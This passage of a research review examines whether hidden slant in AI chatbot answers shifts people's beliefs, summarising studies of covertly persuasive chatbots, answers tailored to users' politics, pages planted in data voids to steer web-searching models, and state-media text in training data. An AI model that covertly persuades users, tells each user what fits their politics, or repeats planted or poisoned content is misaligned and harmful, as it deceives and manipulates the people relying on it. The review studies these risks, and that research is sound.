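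Besides explaining AI, the lesson showed participants examples of manipulation and had them build persuasive messages, so they may have benefited more from learning about persuasion than from learning about AI. There was some sign that they became more discerning. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the AI that had no good cause. But these comparisons involve few people and leave out everyone who refused. People who had taken the lesson also donated to the charity somewhat less often, which is a drawback if the donations were worthwhile.

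Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught people about persuasion without teaching them about AI in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and identified 13 groups of tactics, including appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy. In an experiment with 749 American adults, some participants read about these tactics and practised spotting them. They also read a reminder that a claim that uses them can still be true. All participants then rated how believable they found 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 7.

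The researchers measured discernment as the difference between people's average ratings of true and false claims. The full briefing increased it by 0.42 points on claims about topics participants found unfamiliar (0.03 to 0.80) and by 0.04 points on familiar ones (−0.43 to 0.50). The average increase of 0.23 points was not significant. The two intervals overlap considerably, but in a preregistered test across all the briefings, the briefings' effect depended on familiarity (p = 0.0004). Belief in true claims stayed the same. A simple prompt to think about accuracy did not improve discernment on unfamiliar claims, perhaps because people had no knowledge to draw on.

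This is the best evidence here that another kind of knowledge can partly replace knowledge of the subject, but it has important limits. Participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, and some dropped out, more often in the groups that learned about tactics. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so participants may have learned to tell an AI's attempts at persuasion from the style of a news report. A test with AI-written true claims as well could rule this out.

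Participants also judged single claims instead of talking to an AI that could respond to their doubts. A chatbot can give a slanted account of road charges by choosing which evaluations to describe, without appealing to fear or mentioning a conspiracy. Someone trained to look for manipulative tactics might find none and feel reassured.

### When nobody knows which way the AI leans

AI literacy can make people either more cautious or more compliant. Knowing that language models invent sources gives people a reason to check them, but people who also know how well recent models perform have a reason to defer to them. Those who feel able to spot a bad answer may also check less carefully. People with higher self-rated AI literacy followed the assistant more often in the flood-barrier experiment, but people who said they knew more about AI tended to change their views less in experiments with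 partisan chatbots.

Warnings that succeed in making people cautious about AI can also make them less likely to correct false beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings were based on facts about ChatGPT's makers and training data, but the conversations that followed gave truthful arguments for the economists' consensus, so warned participants kept more of their misconceptions. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that their warning might also reduce the benefit of accurate AI, and they did not test it with a balanced chatbot.

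The weighted-average model from earlier shows when a warning helps. Without a warning, Omar moves halfway from his own rating of 30 toward the chatbot's 70 and ends at 50. If a general warning makes him double his estimate of the chatbot's error, he moves only a fifth of the way and ends at 38. The table compares his final rating with the one he would have reached after a balanced answer, for different amounts of slant in the chatbot's answer.

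| What Omar learns beforehand | If a balanced answer would have implied 60 | If a balanced answer would have implied 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 points too high | 15 points too high |
| AI answers can be slanted | 7 points too low | 3 points too high |
| The true direction and size of the slant | No error | No error |
| The right size but the wrong direction | 10 points too high | 30 points too high |

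A general warning brings Omar closer to the balanced view if most of the answer is slant, but moves him further away if most of it is sound. Knowing the exact slant is better in both cases, because he can correct for it and still learn from the rest. A warning about slant in the wrong direction doubles his error. This could easily happen if politicians accuse a chatbot, without evidence, of favouring their opponents.

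Whether anyone can give the better kind of warning depends on where the slant comes from. A campaign that instructs a chatbot to promote its policy could disclose those instructions, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They point out that such disclosure depends on what the campaign chooses to report, and argue that it should be binding and open to audit. But if the slant arose in training and the developer hasn't noticed it, there are no instructions to disclose. Someone would have to find the slant by testing the model's answers on each subject.

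For now, users can only get a general warning. Orchinik and Rand's result is encouraging because their warning worked without revealing which side the AI would argue for. But their AI was trying to persuade people and always argued for one side. An ordinary answer with a mild slant gives a suspicious reader much less to object to, and warnings failed to protect people in a study of AI writing assistants.

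A general warning may therefore be more useful to people who know the subject. The planner could respond to one by checking whether the chatbot had left out the unfavourable evaluations, while her neighbour could only discount everything it told him. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings worked about equally well at every level of self-rated knowledge, which does not support this idea, but their warnings named a direction and their participants were all mistaken about the subject. A better test would randomly assign both a briefing on the subject and a warning about the AI, and measure on the same scale how much each protects people.

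## Does slant hidden in ordinary AI answers change beliefs?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told a model to persuade people of a given position. With everyday slant, someone asks what a law does, what happened in a strike or whether to start investing, and the answer leans one way without looking like an argument. Laboratory studies show that such answers can change what people think and choose, but hidden persuasion had almost no effect in an eight-week experiment on everyday chatbot use.

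### Partisan answers about obscure subjects

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues told 299 American Democrats and Republicans only that they would use AI language models to complete some tasks. They randomly gave each person either a neutral version of GPT-3.5 or one with hidden instructions that made its answers liberal or conservative.

For one task, the researchers picked four subjects that few people know much about. Liberals usually support two of them: multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking. Conservatives usually support the other two: a unilateral foreign policy and covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage. Each participant rated one subject from each pair on a 7-point scale, asked the model about it, and rated it again. Most people used the model like a search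 engine. About 81 percent began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6 percent asked for its opinion.

The table shows how the slanted models changed the odds of a shift in the conservative direction, compared with the neutral model. The odds ratios are calculated from the published regression coefficients, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Subject | Participants | Liberal model | Conservative model |
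|---|---|---|---|
| Usually supported by conservatives | Democrats | 0.43* | 2.7* |
| Usually supported by conservatives | Republicans | 0.45* | 1.2 |
| Usually supported by liberals | Democrats | 1.0 | 4.2* |
| Usually supported by liberals | Republicans | 1.2 | 4.1* |

People moved toward the model's side in five of the eight comparisons, sometimes against their own party's usual position. The sizes of these shifts are uncertain because only about 50 people from each party used each model. For example, the ratio of 2.7 has a 95 percent interval from about 1.3 to 5.4.

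The liberal model had no additional effect on the liberal topics because the neutral model had already moved people in a liberal direction. The neutral model declined to take a side on 76 percent of the items in a test of political views. A chatbot that avoids giving opinions can apparently still change people's views, although some of the change may have come from people learning what a wildlife law does.

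The results were the same among people who said they had known nothing about the subject, so slant can shape new opinions as well as change existing ones. But Fisher and colleagues did not compare this group with people who knew something about the subject, so knowledge may still protect people. Because the subjects were obscure, the study probably included few people who knew about them.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They sent the model a draft budget, discussed its feedback with it and submitted a final version. Democrats who used the conservative model moved about 8 percent of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who used the liberal model moved about as much in the opposite direction. People know roughly what schools and police do, so slant can influence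 them on familiar subjects too, at least when they have no settled view on the specific decision.

In the budget task, the slanted and neutral models used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative model wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one wrote about equity and vulnerable residents. Checking each sentence of such answers might reveal nothing false.

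### Does noticing the slant help?

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model had been biased. Among those who had used a slanted model, 54 percent said it probably or definitely had been. Fewer may have detected the slant, because some people will call any AI biased. Subtracting the share of neutral-model users who said the same would correct for that.

Fisher and colleagues report that noticing the bias made no significant difference to how much people's views shifted, and that self-reported knowledge of AI slightly reduced the effect. Both conclusions are weakly supported, because the researchers describe adding noticing and AI knowledge to their analysis as control variables, which can't show whether slant shifted some people's views less than others'.

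Suppose each slanted model moves people 10 points in its own direction, and noticing the slant halves that shift. People who noticed would end up 5 points more conservative than people who didn't when using the liberal model, and 5 points more liberal when using the conservative one. These differences would cancel out, so the analysis would miss the effect of noticing.

The result for AI knowledge has the same problem. It was clearly significant only among Democrats on the conservative subjects, and it may mean only that the 49 Democrats who said they knew more about AI moved in a liberal direction whichever model they used. To find out whether noticing bias or knowing about AI protects people, researchers would have to compare the slant's effect on people who noticed, or who knew more, with its effect on those who didn't. Even that comparison would be doubtful for noticing, because people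 judge whether a model was biased after it has influenced them.

An experiment on shopping avoids this difficulty by telling a randomly chosen group about the slant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people who often read e-books browsed a real catalogue of Kindle titles and chose one to receive. When a chatbot secretly promoted certain titles, using any approach it liked, 61.2 percent of people chose a promoted book. Other participants were told beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw those products labelled "Sponsored". They still chose promoted books much more often than people who saw the same kind of placement without persuasion.

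Book buyers may have had good reason to ignore the label, because a sponsored novel can still be enjoyable. It is harder to explain why warnings would fail on political questions, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) cites a study in which slanted AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after an explicit warning. A writing assistant suggests the next few words, so a user who accepts its suggestions writes one side of the case without reading an argument from the AI. However, Fisher and colleagues describe earlier results on autocomplete suggestions as mixed.

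### Accurate history with a political lean

Slant can also influence people when every statement is accurate. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events. These were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for six days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

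Participants read summaries from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. For the default GPT-4o version, the researchers told the model to write as a historian and teacher, and didn't mention politics. For two other versions, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

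| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

GPT-4o's default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. They left readers with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did, by what would be about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. The difference was barely statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.27 standard deviations. The comparison doesn't show which version was more balanced. In further tests without readers, GPT-4o also tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way, including anti-union protests and race riots.

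The liberal framing moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by nearly the same amount, between 0.18 and 0.21 points on the 5-point scale, as Coppock's account of parallel persuasion would predict. The effect of the conservative framing fits that account less well because it was significant only among conservatives.

The default summaries had no significant effect within any of the three groups, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect in each. But if all three groups had been unaffected, the overall average wouldn't have moved either. If each group contained a third of the participants, the study had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations in any one group.

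In this experiment, Shu and colleagues studied only two events, found similar results for each, and compared readers by ideology instead of knowledge. Their published comparisons therefore don't support the claim, made in some summaries, that AI influenced readers more on obscure events. That claim may come from PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, which quotes a researcher on whether people have "well-formed, strongly-held attitudes" about these events. A lack of firm attitudes could well explain why short summaries influenced readers at all, but to test this, researchers would have to include events that most readers already know well.

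The finding on default summaries is compatible with that of Aldahoul and colleagues, although their politically leaning models had no detectable effect on opinions about subjects such as gun control when not instructed to argue. Converted to standard deviations, the odds ratio from their experiment has an interval from about −0.11 to 0.09, which overlaps with the interval for the default summaries. A true effect of 0.05 would fit both studies. People may also have firmer opinions about gun control than about a strike in 1919, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that this mattered.

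*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of about 600 people, found that spoken conversations with a non-directive version of a model, which was not instructed to persuade, detectably changed people's opinions relative to a control group. The effect was larger among people who had disagreed with the model at the start, which may be partly because they had more room to move toward its view.

### Advice with a hidden aim

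People also ask chatbots for practical advice, and a company could profit from slanting it. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps work. They then discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. The researchers gave some versions of the model a hidden aim that would benefit its owner, such as selling products, collecting data or making users dependent on the chatbot. Other versions had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim.

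Before and after the conversation, participants rated a statement about its topic from 0 to 100. For example, people who asked about investing rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. In a smaller replication with 115 people, beliefs changed by almost the same amount with Gemini 2.5 Flash as they had with GPT-4o.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether software can estimate from a transcript how much someone's beliefs changed. None of the scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasive tactics tracked the size of the change. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but these account for only 9 to 25 percent of the variation.

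Some of the remaining variation is probably noise. The comparison with the detection methods used the size of each change regardless of direction, so a carelessly placed slider counted as a change of belief. The result also applies only to detection software, not to whether users notice manipulation themselves. But it suggests that a regulator couldn't measure a chatbot's influence just by searching its conversations for suspicious tactics.

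A slanted AI may not need special tactics to sway people. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sabour and colleagues in which people shifted toward harmful options in financial and emotional decisions after talking to an AI with a hidden aim. An AI with only the hidden aim was nearly as effective as one that also used explicit psychological strategies.

Advice can also lean one way without a hidden aim. Gorodnichenko and Heil (*What Would Jeeves Do?*, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly chose some to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally advised them to spend less. This advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. It hardly changed how uncertain they were, how they explained inflation or how well they understood economics.

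Cutting back may have been good advice for many of these households, so the slant wasn't necessarily a fault. But the experiment shows that an AI can change what people do without much changing what they believe. A study that measured only beliefs could miss much of the influence of slanted advice.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

Participants in all these experiments met the slant because researchers had arranged for them to ask about the subject. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let the subject come up by itself. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

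- The stealth group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against the participant's earlier view.
- The comparison group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

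If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier calculations, the overt conversation moved people by 9 points and the stealth chatbot by less than 1. The 9 points are close to the average effect in the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so Kalla's participants were no harder to persuade than other people in an overtly persuasive conversation.

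Based on the experiment's size, a rough 95 percent interval for the stealth effect is −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations, assuming three equal groups and no dropouts. Adjusting for people's first ratings could narrow that to about −0.02 to 0.09, while dropouts would widen it. The true effect could well be zero and is unlikely to be more than about a third of the overt effect.

With an average effect this small, the data also can't show who was easiest to persuade. Even with adjustment for first ratings, the gap between better and less informed people would have to exceed about 0.10 standard deviations, three times the average effect, to be statistically significant. Finding no difference by knowledge or interest in politics would therefore be weak evidence that the groups were equally easy to persuade.

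### Why was the hidden effect so small?

The obvious explanation is that people seldom discussed the policy. People use chatbots for recipes, emails and homework, and may go weeks without mentioning a particular tax or regulation. The average effect is the share of people who discuss the policy multiplied by the average effect on those who do, assuming the chatbot doesn't influence anyone else's view of it.

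| Share of people who discuss the policy | Effect on them that would give an average of 0.034 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 standard deviations |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

The averages alone don't show why the stealth chatbot was less persuasive overall than the overt one. Perhaps only one person in ten discussed the policy with it, and it was nearly as persuasive as the overt chatbot in those conversations. Users would then be protected by what they happen to talk about. Alternatively, everyone may have discussed the policy, and hidden persuasion was about a tenth as effective because of something about the hidden arguments or how people respond to them.

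The two steps in this calculation are what Zaller called receiving and accepting a message. An earlier study that Kalla worked on, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), also took both steps into account when comparing the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning.

The hidden arguments may also have been weaker. An overt persuader can spend a whole conversation on one policy and make dozens of claims about it, but a chatbot that has to hide its persuasion while helping someone plan a budget may make only a few.

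Timing could also account for some of the gap, but not a tenfold difference. The overt conversation came after the weeks of ordinary chatbot use. If participants answered the final questions soon afterwards, the overt effect had little time to fade, while any effect the stealth chatbot had in the second week had been fading for more than a month. But if the overt effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month, still four times the stealth effect.

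Resistance to opposing views is a less convincing explanation. In the *Science* experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI moved further than average, and Fisher and colleagues' participants moved against their party's usual position. If Kalla's overt conversation also argued against people's earlier views, resistance should have weakened its effect too. The explanation still has some support, because the stealth chatbot always argued against what people already thought, and Shu and colleagues found that a conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

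A fourth group would help separate these explanations. The researchers would ask its members to have one conversation about the policy with a chatbot that slants its answers but hides its purpose. If their views shifted nearly as much as the overt group's, the stealth chatbot must have failed mainly because the policy seldom came up. If their views hardly shifted, hidden slant itself has little effect, at least on a policy people already have a view about.

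### Attention as a limit on persuasion

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate AI's persuasive risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar argument about attention. People in experiments have agreed to take part, which may mean they don't hold their opinions very firmly, and they read long, detailed messages. Outside experiments, most people ignore political messages.

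Tadepalli's examples come mainly from election campaigns and foreign propaganda. One campaign used AI chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections, and only 1.7 percent replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters contacted. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns were trying out AI texting to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to change their minds.

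Tadepalli also points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in 2026. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about AI persuasion, because a one-point advertising effect could easily go unnoticed when polls can miss by four points, and an advertisement made with AI isn't necessarily more persuasive than any other. The low reply rate to campaign texts supports his argument better because it measures attention directly.

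Inattention protects people less when they start the conversation themselves. A voter can ignore a text message from a campaign, but someone who asks a chatbot about covenant marriage wants to read the answer and has no reason to expect a campaign behind it. The campaign's reach then depends on what users want to know rather than on whether it can get them to listen, and Kalla's participants may rarely have asked about the policy in question.

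In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence outside experiments. He distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Hidden slant can fall between the two, because readers can inspect the reasons a slanted answer gives but not the ones it leaves out.

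### What if the slant were broader or lasted longer?

People may use chatbots for years, far longer than eight weeks. If the stealth effect kept growing at the same rate and none of it faded, it would reach about 0.22 standard deviations after a year, more than half the effect of one overt conversation. But if people retain only 40 percent of a shift after a month, roughly as in the *Science* experiments, fading would soon offset most of the new influence. The effect would level off at about 0.04 standard deviations, and a regular user would reach about four-fifths of that within eight weeks.

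The case for longer use therefore depends on how quickly hidden influence fades, and the evidence is mixed. In the contests between AI and human persuaders, most of the AI's effect was gone after five to ten months. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found that brief conversations changed how people judged moral violations, and that the effect was somewhat larger two weeks later. That chatbot was designed to persuade, though, and two weeks is too short to show what happens over a year.

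A slanted chatbot could also lean the same way on many subjects, which would give it more chances to influence each person. Someone who never asks about a particular tax may ask about rent, wages or energy bills. Suppose the slant moved opinions on each of 50 policies by 0.034 standard deviations, and opinions on any two policies had a correlation of 0.2. A person's average opinion would then move by about 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the shift on a single policy, because averages vary less between people than single opinions do, but a fifth of the effect of Kalla's overt conversation. This calculation doesn't show whether such small shifts matter when millions of people use the same chatbot.

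Some chatbots may favour the user's own side. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, so two people may get different answers to the same question about an election. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes a way to study this. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same questions from their own accounts, with memory switched on and off. AI models from two companies then rated how far each answer favoured Democrats or Republicans.

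Kalla's experiment didn't test slant that matches users' existing views, because the stealth chatbot always opposed its users. Fisher and colleagues found that liberal answers made Democrats less favourable toward conservative subjects, so slant can push people further in the direction they already lean. People may also be less likely to question an answer they agree with.

The most serious gap in the field evidence concerns subjects on which people have no view. The stealth chatbot argued against each participant's earlier view, so the experiment provides little evidence about subjects a person has never considered. People may need a chatbot most on those subjects. Someone who asks what the Lacey Act is, which e-book to buy or what to do about rising prices has chosen the topic and wants an answer, so a slanted chatbot doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up.

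## Which users and subjects are most exposed to hidden slant?

People's exposure to hidden slant depends on how far each answer moves them, how often they ask about the subject, how slanted the answers are, and whether anything corrects them afterwards. A transport planner probably resists a slanted answer about road charges better than her neighbour does, but she may ask an AI about them every working day, while he asks only when the council announces something.

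### Twenty small pushes or one large one

Suppose every answer about road charges leans 10 points further toward the charge than a balanced answer would. The neighbour asks once a month and absorbs a fifth of the slant, so the chatbot pushes his opinion by 2 points. The planner absorbs only 3 percent of the slant, or 0.3 points per answer, but she asks twenty times a month, which adds up to 6 points. The calculation is:

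push per month = questions per month × slant of each answer × share absorbed × share left uncorrected

Nothing corrects either person's beliefs in this example, so the last term is 1. His beliefs are almost seven times as easy to shift, but she receives three times as much push.

The sum adds up the individual shifts but doesn't predict final opinions, partly because the effects fade. If both people keep 40 percent of a shift from one month to the next, roughly as in the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, his total shift would level off at about 3.3 points and hers at 10. Fading lowers both totals but leaves their ratio unchanged.

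The sum also leaves out saturation. A slant of 10 points can't move anyone by more than 10, however often they ask. If each answer closes a fifth of his remaining distance to the slanted position and 3 percent of hers, he still moves 2 points in the first month, but she moves 4.6 instead of 6. If the effect didn't fade, after a year he would have moved 9.3 points and she would have moved almost the full 10, so her knowledge would have delayed the effect but not prevented it.

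This assumes that each answer adds to the shift in her beliefs. If the planner's twenty answers repeat the same few claims, the first may cause most of the shift, and her total could be closer to 0.3 points than to 6. She also reads evaluations and talks to colleagues between questions, which may move her opinion back. Frequent use can therefore outweigh resistance, depending on how much new material the answers contain and what else the person reads.

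### Who asks chatbots about what?

People who are most interested in news are the most likely to use a chatbot for it. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 percent of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. The share was 19 percent among people who were extremely interested in news and 7 percent among those who were not very interested. It was 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. Only 1 percent of people called AI their main source of news.

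More educated people are also more likely to use chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults and found that 34 percent used chatbots for at least one health-related reason. The share was 44 percent among college graduates and 23 percent among people with a high school education or less.

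That gap in use may offset a gap in susceptibility. In *Just the Facts*, an AI conversation moved less educated people by an estimated 15.6 points and more educated people by 10.4. If slanted health answers had the same effects, less educated people who ask would still shift more, but the average shift across everyone in each group, including those who never ask, would be about 3.6 points for people with a high school education or less and 4.6 points for graduates. This is only a rough illustration, because the topics differ, the education groups don't match, and Kikuchi and colleagues asked whether people ever used chatbots for health, not how often.

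Chatbot use also varies with age and income. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. Two-thirds of adults under 30 used them, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 and over. Among upper-income adults, 66 percent used them, compared with 41 percent of lower-income adults. But 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so people can encounter a slanted AI answer without opening a chatbot.

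Elections temporarily increase the number of people exposed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 13 percent of eligible British voters used a chatbot in 2024 to find information relevant to their vote. Lepper (2026) reports a poll for the think tank Demos in which one in five voters had used an AI service to find out about the 2026 council and devolved elections. The surveys asked different questions, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of growth.

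Young voters may combine frequent use with little prior knowledge. In *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, Luxton, Frelin and colleagues surveyed people in Scotland in the week before the 2026 parliamentary election. Of all respondents, 71 percent had never used a chatbot for anything related to the election, but 25 percent of those aged 25 to 34 had done so often or very often. Seven percent of all respondents, and 13 percent of those aged 16 to 24, had used one to help them decide how to vote. First-time voters have had fewer chances to learn about the parties, though the survey did not test this. The youngest group was also more likely to agree that AI is biased (48 percent, compared with 40 percent overall).

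Most conversations with chatbots aren't about politics. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80 percent. The share seeking information rose from 14 to 24 percent, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. That category includes questions about both current events and choosing a health plan, so it is too broad to show how often people ask about contested subjects. OpenAI data does measure health separately, at more than 5 percent of all messages, according to eMarketer's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*.

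Evidence on financial questions is more limited. A study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that users over 36 asked relatively more about finance, careers and civic subjects, while users aged 18 to 25 asked more about education and programming. Older people may use chatbots less but ask relatively more questions where a slanted answer could be harmful.

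The Reuters Institute found that 44 percent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. In several persuasion experiments, effects were larger among people who trusted AI more, so the people who ask chatbots for information most often may be influenced more by each answer than the average participant.

Frequent users aren't experts on everything they ask about. A transport planner may know road charging thoroughly and still ask the same chatbot about a foreign election, a pension or a drug she has just been prescribed. Surveys that find heavy use among educated or interested people therefore don't show that these people understand the subjects they ask about. Curious people may ask more questions about unfamiliar subjects than other people do, because they ask about more things.

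### Answers that depend on the person asking

A chatbot's political slant varies from user to user. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The scripted users revealed a randomly assigned opinion through small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models scored the answers from 0 to 10, and in a sample checked by a human coder, 78 percent of the AI scores were within one point of the human's.

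The systems handled abortion very differently. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users, 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing, and 4.8 for strongly conservative users. Google's Gemma took no position in any of its 900 answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. When Grok 4.3 took a position, it favoured restrictions on average, and more strongly for conservative users.

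Average scores can hide slant. Timoneda points out that a system that refuses every question, one that gives everyone a balanced answer, and one that gives liberals liberal answers and conservatives conservative ones could all average 5. The pattern can also change with a new release. On abortion, Grok 3's answers shifted toward both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3's shifted only toward conservative users.

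A small slant in a system's default answers could matter most for users who have no view on the subject. They have no opinion to reveal, so they get the default answer, and they have little to weigh it against. People who already hold a view may reveal it and get answers that push them further in the same direction, but they have less room to move that way.

The conversations probably overstate how often chatbots take sides in ordinary use, because people seldom ask a chatbot for its opinion, as Fisher and colleagues found, let alone press twice for one. But Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing either, and such an answer can still be slanted by what it leaves out.

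Political questionnaires are an even less reliable guide to the answers people get. Timoneda describes an audit by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. So we can't predict how a model will describe a particular tax from its lean on a broad question about taxation.

### Subjects with few independent sources

Slant can also come from the text a model learned from or finds online. A "data void" is a subject on which little reliable information exists, so anyone who publishes a page about it has little competition. In a conventional search, an odd mix of blogs and forums might warn the reader that the sources are weak, but a chatbot turns the same pages into one fluent answer.

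In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this by publishing one page on each of 56 such subjects and asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro about them. The planted pages appeared in 31 percent of the tests. When a model cited or used a planted page, it gave a warning only 26.8 percent of the time. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

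Every subject tested was a data void, so these results don't show how much harder it would be to influence answers on a well-covered subject. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone believed the answers. They cite work by Alyukov and colleagues, who found that Kremlin-linked websites appeared in chatbot answers because other sources were scarce, not because of the volume of propaganda.

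A subject can also have plenty of text that mostly reflects one source. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese-language part of a public training dataset for passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64 percent of documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites.

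Waight and colleagues tested whether such text could change a model's answers by training a small open model further on it. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Training on other Chinese news about similar events had a weaker effect. Commercial models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

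Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models questioned in that language were more favourable to governments that controlled the media more tightly. This result is a correlation and could have other causes, such as cultural differences in how people write about their leaders. The additional training supports the researchers' explanation, but they could only do it with a small model.

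The original audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author of the study, has since found that newer models complete distinctive state-media phrases at substantially higher rates. This shows that the models have learned more of the phrases, but not that their answers are more slanted. However, Waight and colleagues also report that their comparisons between languages and countries held for newer models.

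Speakers of less widely used languages may be especially exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, found that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. Russian has far more text, but that may not help. Russian law suppresses opposing views on certain topics, so a disproportionate share of pages repeat the state's position. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers filtered Russian-language text on those topics for this reason.

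These findings suggest that familiarity with a subject may not always protect people from slanted answers. People are usually familiar with their own country's leader, yet answers about that leader may be among the most slanted. Knowledge protects people best when it comes from a different source than the chatbot's training text, so years of following the news may not help a reader notice the slant if the news and the training text came from the same ministry.

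### What happens after the answer

Hidden slant is harder to notice in subjects where users get little feedback on the answers. A programmer whose code fails learns within seconds that the answer was wrong, but someone who reads a one-sided account of a 1919 strike may never find out. Few people go back years later to check whether a road charge did what the chatbot predicted. Shoppers find out whether the book they bought was any good, but not whether they would have preferred one the chatbot didn't mention.

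The puzzle experiments suggested that people learn to distrust a source mainly when something exposes its mistakes. Professionals may have colleagues, tests and records that expose errors, but most other users don't. Slant is also harder to correct than error, because readers are unlikely to see anything that conflicts with an omission.

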